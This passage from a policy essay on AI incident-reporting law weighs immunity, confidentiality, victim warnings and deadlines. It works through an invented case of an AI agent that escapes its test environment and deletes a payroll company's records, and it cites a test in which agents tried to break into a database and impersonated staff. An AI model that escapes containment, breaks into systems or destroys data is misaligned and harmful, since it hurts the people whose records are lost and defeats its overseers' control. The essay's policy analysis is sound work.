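Publication does make it riskier for the developer to misstate what happened on the payroll company's server. If the developer claimed in the April report that the agent had only briefly viewed a few files, the payroll company could publicly contradict it. But publication doesn't help bring out the February warning, because the payroll company doesn't know about it.

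### A use restriction on both reports, with immunity for volunteers

Under the last design, nobody can use either report as evidence against the developer, but outsiders can read both, except for trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. This is close to the rule for railroad accident reports. Regulators also can't penalize the developer for the conduct it disclosed in March.

The regulator can read both reports and order the developer to repair its test environment. Whether it can also impose a fine depends on how far the immunity extends. The payroll company, the worker and the public learn from the March report that an engineer gave a warning, so the company and the worker know to ask for the email. They still have to prove their case with the email itself, but that is much easier than looking for a warning that might not exist.

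The developer still faces bad publicity, and this design helps it little if it fears publicity more than lawsuits. The regulator could delay publication until the developer had repaired the test environment. The delay would also keep other attackers from using the same weakness, but customers would have to wait for the information.

The immunity is harder to design. The manager put off a repair after a clear warning, and if the developer pays no penalty for the delay, other managers may take the same risk. Guerrero and Innes found that pollution rose in states that gave complete immunity to companies that reported themselves. A legislature could exclude ignored warnings from the immunity, but then a developer would have a reason to leave those warnings out of its report.

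The use restriction reduces this problem. The developer can mention the warning knowing that the regulator must prove it with the email, not the report. The developer still takes a risk, because the regulator learns from the report where to look. A ban on evidence derived from the report would remove that risk, as the FAA's rule does for pilots, but the regulator would then struggle to bring any case after reading a frank report. For a company that ignored a warning, the narrower use restriction seems a fair compromise.

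### Warning the payroll company

None of these designs ensures that the payroll company hears about the intrusion in time. The regulator knew about it on 6 March, more than a week before the last good backup expired. Under the three designs that keep the March report confidential, an official who warned the company might break the law.

The law should therefore require the developer to warn any company whose systems its agent has entered, and let the regulator give the warning if the developer doesn't. SAFE, the Linux Foundation's proposed exchange for AI incident reports, has a similar rule. According to TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, a participant would notify the affected organisation immediately, notify exposed customers within 72 hours and file a confidential report within four business days. Under that timetable, the payroll company could have saved its records.

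A developer that has to warn the victim will get less benefit from confidentiality, because the payroll company could start preparing a lawsuit sooner and is free to tell a journalist. The law can limit this effect by requiring the warning to include only the facts needed to check for damage, such as the date, the server and what the agent tried to do. The developer could give its explanation of why the agent escaped only to the regulator.

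### When a near miss turns out to be serious

The agent deleted the records on 2 March, so the incident was never a near miss. If its legal category depends on what happened, the 6 March report was mandatory, and the developer mistook it for a voluntary one. Under the design that protects only voluntary reports, the developer would lose protection on 24 March for a report it had written in good faith. Lawyers who knew this would tell other developers to treat every voluntary report as unprotected.

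Drafters can solve this by fixing each report's status when the company files it, based on what the company knew or could have found with a reasonable search. The March report then keeps its protection. The April report adds the new facts under the rules for mandatory reports and refers to the March report for the rest.

This fits the phased reporting that Wei and Heim suggest for severe incidents, in which a company sends a short notice soon after discovery and adds its findings later. Arnold and Llerena would allow the same if reporting quickly would interfere with stopping the incident. The Frontier Model Forum objects to deadlines that assume a company already knows the root cause.

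The drawback is that the most informative report on a serious incident may stay shielded permanently because the company filed it early. The parties will also argue about what a reasonable search involves. Without the search requirement, though, a developer could keep its protection by taking care not to learn bad news. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies have an incentive to skip them or do them badly. For an escaped agent, the law could set a minimum search, such as reviewing every command the agent ran and asking the affected company to check its files.

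Immunity needs a separate rule. The FAA's waiver for pilots excludes accidents, which works because a pilot normally knows right away if there has been one. A developer may not know for weeks what its agent destroyed. Developers couldn't count on immunity that was cancelled when damage was discovered, but keeping the immunity in full would mean the developer faced no penalty for destroying 6,000 people's records.

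The regulator could instead waive the punitive part of the penalty and still make the developer pay to rebuild the records as far as possible. The payroll company could sue for any other losses. This would deter carelessness less than a full fine would, but the victim would not bear the cost of the regulator's leniency toward the developer.

Companies can also use a definition to stay out of the mandatory tier. Wei and Heim describe state laws that exempted encrypted data from the duty to report a breach. Under these laws, companies did not report breaches even when the thief had also stolen the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. The same legal protections for both tiers would not solve this problem, because a company may want to avoid the duty to report, whatever protections come with it. GovAI's plan to require reports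 of near misses would put the payroll incident in the mandatory tier from the start, but companies would then argue over whether an event was serious enough to count as a near miss.

### Extra detail on a required form

Suppose the April form requires the developer to explain what the agent did but not why it was able to do it, and the developer adds a paragraph about the engineer's warning. If the law shields only voluntary reports, it is unclear whether that paragraph is protected, because the developer volunteered it in a mandatory report. Kentucky's courts had to separate required from voluntary material in hospital records.

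Croxton and colleagues recommend forms that require very little information but allow as much as possible. That is sensible for a voluntary hub, but in a two-tier system its effect depends on the legal protections. If the law protects everything a developer volunteers, a short list of required questions would leave plaintiffs with almost nothing to use. If the regulator publishes the whole form, the developer would have little reason to add anything to the few required answers.

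The simplest way to draft the law is to give the whole document the same protection, as CIRCIA does. But a company might then attach damaging emails in the hope of keeping them out of court. The law could protect the attached copy of the engineer's email, but the original should stay open to discovery.

A legislature that wants to leave mandatory reports unprotected could add a separate, legally protected annex for voluntary analysis. Developers would then put all the informative material in the annex. To prevent this, the main form would have to ask about causes directly, including whether anyone had warned of the weakness before. If someone had, a developer that answered "no" would be making a false statement, which is much riskier than leaving out something the form didn't ask about. But developers tend to give guarded answers to direct questions, and the people who write the form can't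 foresee every question that will matter.

### Filing to gain immunity

Suppose the payroll company had noticed a strange login and called the developer on 5 March. The developer had planned to keep quiet, but it files a voluntary report the next day and claims immunity. The regulator gives up a penalty for a report it would probably have received from the payroll company anyway.

The solution is to grant immunity only if a developer reports the incident before learning that an outsider has noticed it. A developer that reported later would still get the use restriction. The FAA is more generous to pilots and may waive their penalties even if a controller saw the mistake. It can detect many of those mistakes in other ways but still benefits from the pilot's explanation. An AI regulator has more to gain from reports of incidents that nobody else can see.

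A reader commenting on CircleID's essay used this difference in visibility to argue against immunity. The reader noted that air traffic controllers can watch aircraft without anyone's report, while a body that relies on AI companies to volunteer evidence has no comparable leverage. The reader also thought it would be hard to persuade lawmakers to grant AI companies immunity. Immunity would be easier to defend if it covered only hidden incidents, which the regulator might otherwise never learn about.

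Developers may need less encouragement to report an incident if an outsider already knows about it. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an October test in which the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task. The agents searched for answers on the live website of the research group Epoch AI, tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. Nobody was harmed and no regulator required a report, but both organisations published detailed accounts. Neely attributes this to each organisation's certainty that the other would publish. This is only one case, and he concedes that both had reputations to protect, but it suggests that neither needed immunity to report the incident.

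If legislators draft the rule carelessly, it would discourage developers from warning victims before filing. A developer that warned the payroll company first would lose its immunity, because an outsider would then know about the incident. The law should therefore ignore any knowledge that came from the developer's own warning. The parties may still dispute who knew what and when, so developers should have to keep a record of outside contacts about an incident.

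A developer could also send the regulator summaries of thousands of odd test results and later claim that one of them covered the payroll incident. Immunity should apply only if the report describes the failure clearly enough for the regulator to act on and the developer fixes it. The FAA's program for companies also excludes repeat violations with the same root cause. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from gaining immunity by reporting the same faulty test environment every month.

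These conditions will discourage some reports of minor problems because they make each report more work. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise reports so that no company is punished for finding problems. A regulator could accept these summaries alongside the detailed reports, but without granting immunity for them, since it can't check whether an unnamed company has fixed anything.

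### Late filing

InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026) describes a US bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would give developers seven days from discovering an incident to report it, with fines of up to $2 million for violations. The bill could cover attempts to gain unauthorised access as well as technical failures. If so, the developer's seven days would start on 3 March, when its staff stopped the agent, rather than on 24 March, as they would under the harm-based law in the invented case.

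Starting the reporting deadline at discovery is fairer than starting it at the incident, and it also encourages companies to check old logs. Suppose a developer reviews last year's tests and finds an escape that nobody noticed at the time. If the deadline ran from the date of the escape, the developer would already have missed it and would have less reason to report. But the regulator can't easily tell when a company discovered an incident. Records of who opened which logs, and when, would help if the law required developers to keep them.

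The penalty for lateness also has to make the deadline matter while leaving a late developer some reason to file. If the developer hadn't filed in March, missed the 8 April deadline and lost every protection on 9 April, its lawyers might advise it to stay silent and hope the payroll company didn't call the regulator.

A better rule would remove protection in stages. The developer would lose any immunity at the deadline but keep the use restriction until the regulator first asked about the incident. If the developer then refused to answer and the regulator had to issue a subpoena, the developer would lose its remaining protections, as under CISA's proposed rule for cyber incidents. A fine that grew each day would give the developer a reason to file in April instead of June.

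This lets a developer that files late keep some protection it arguably doesn't deserve, and gives its lawyers more time to prepare a convenient account. Requiring the developer to preserve its logs from the day its staff stop the agent can limit that advantage. A developer that deletes them should lose every protection, even if it files on time.
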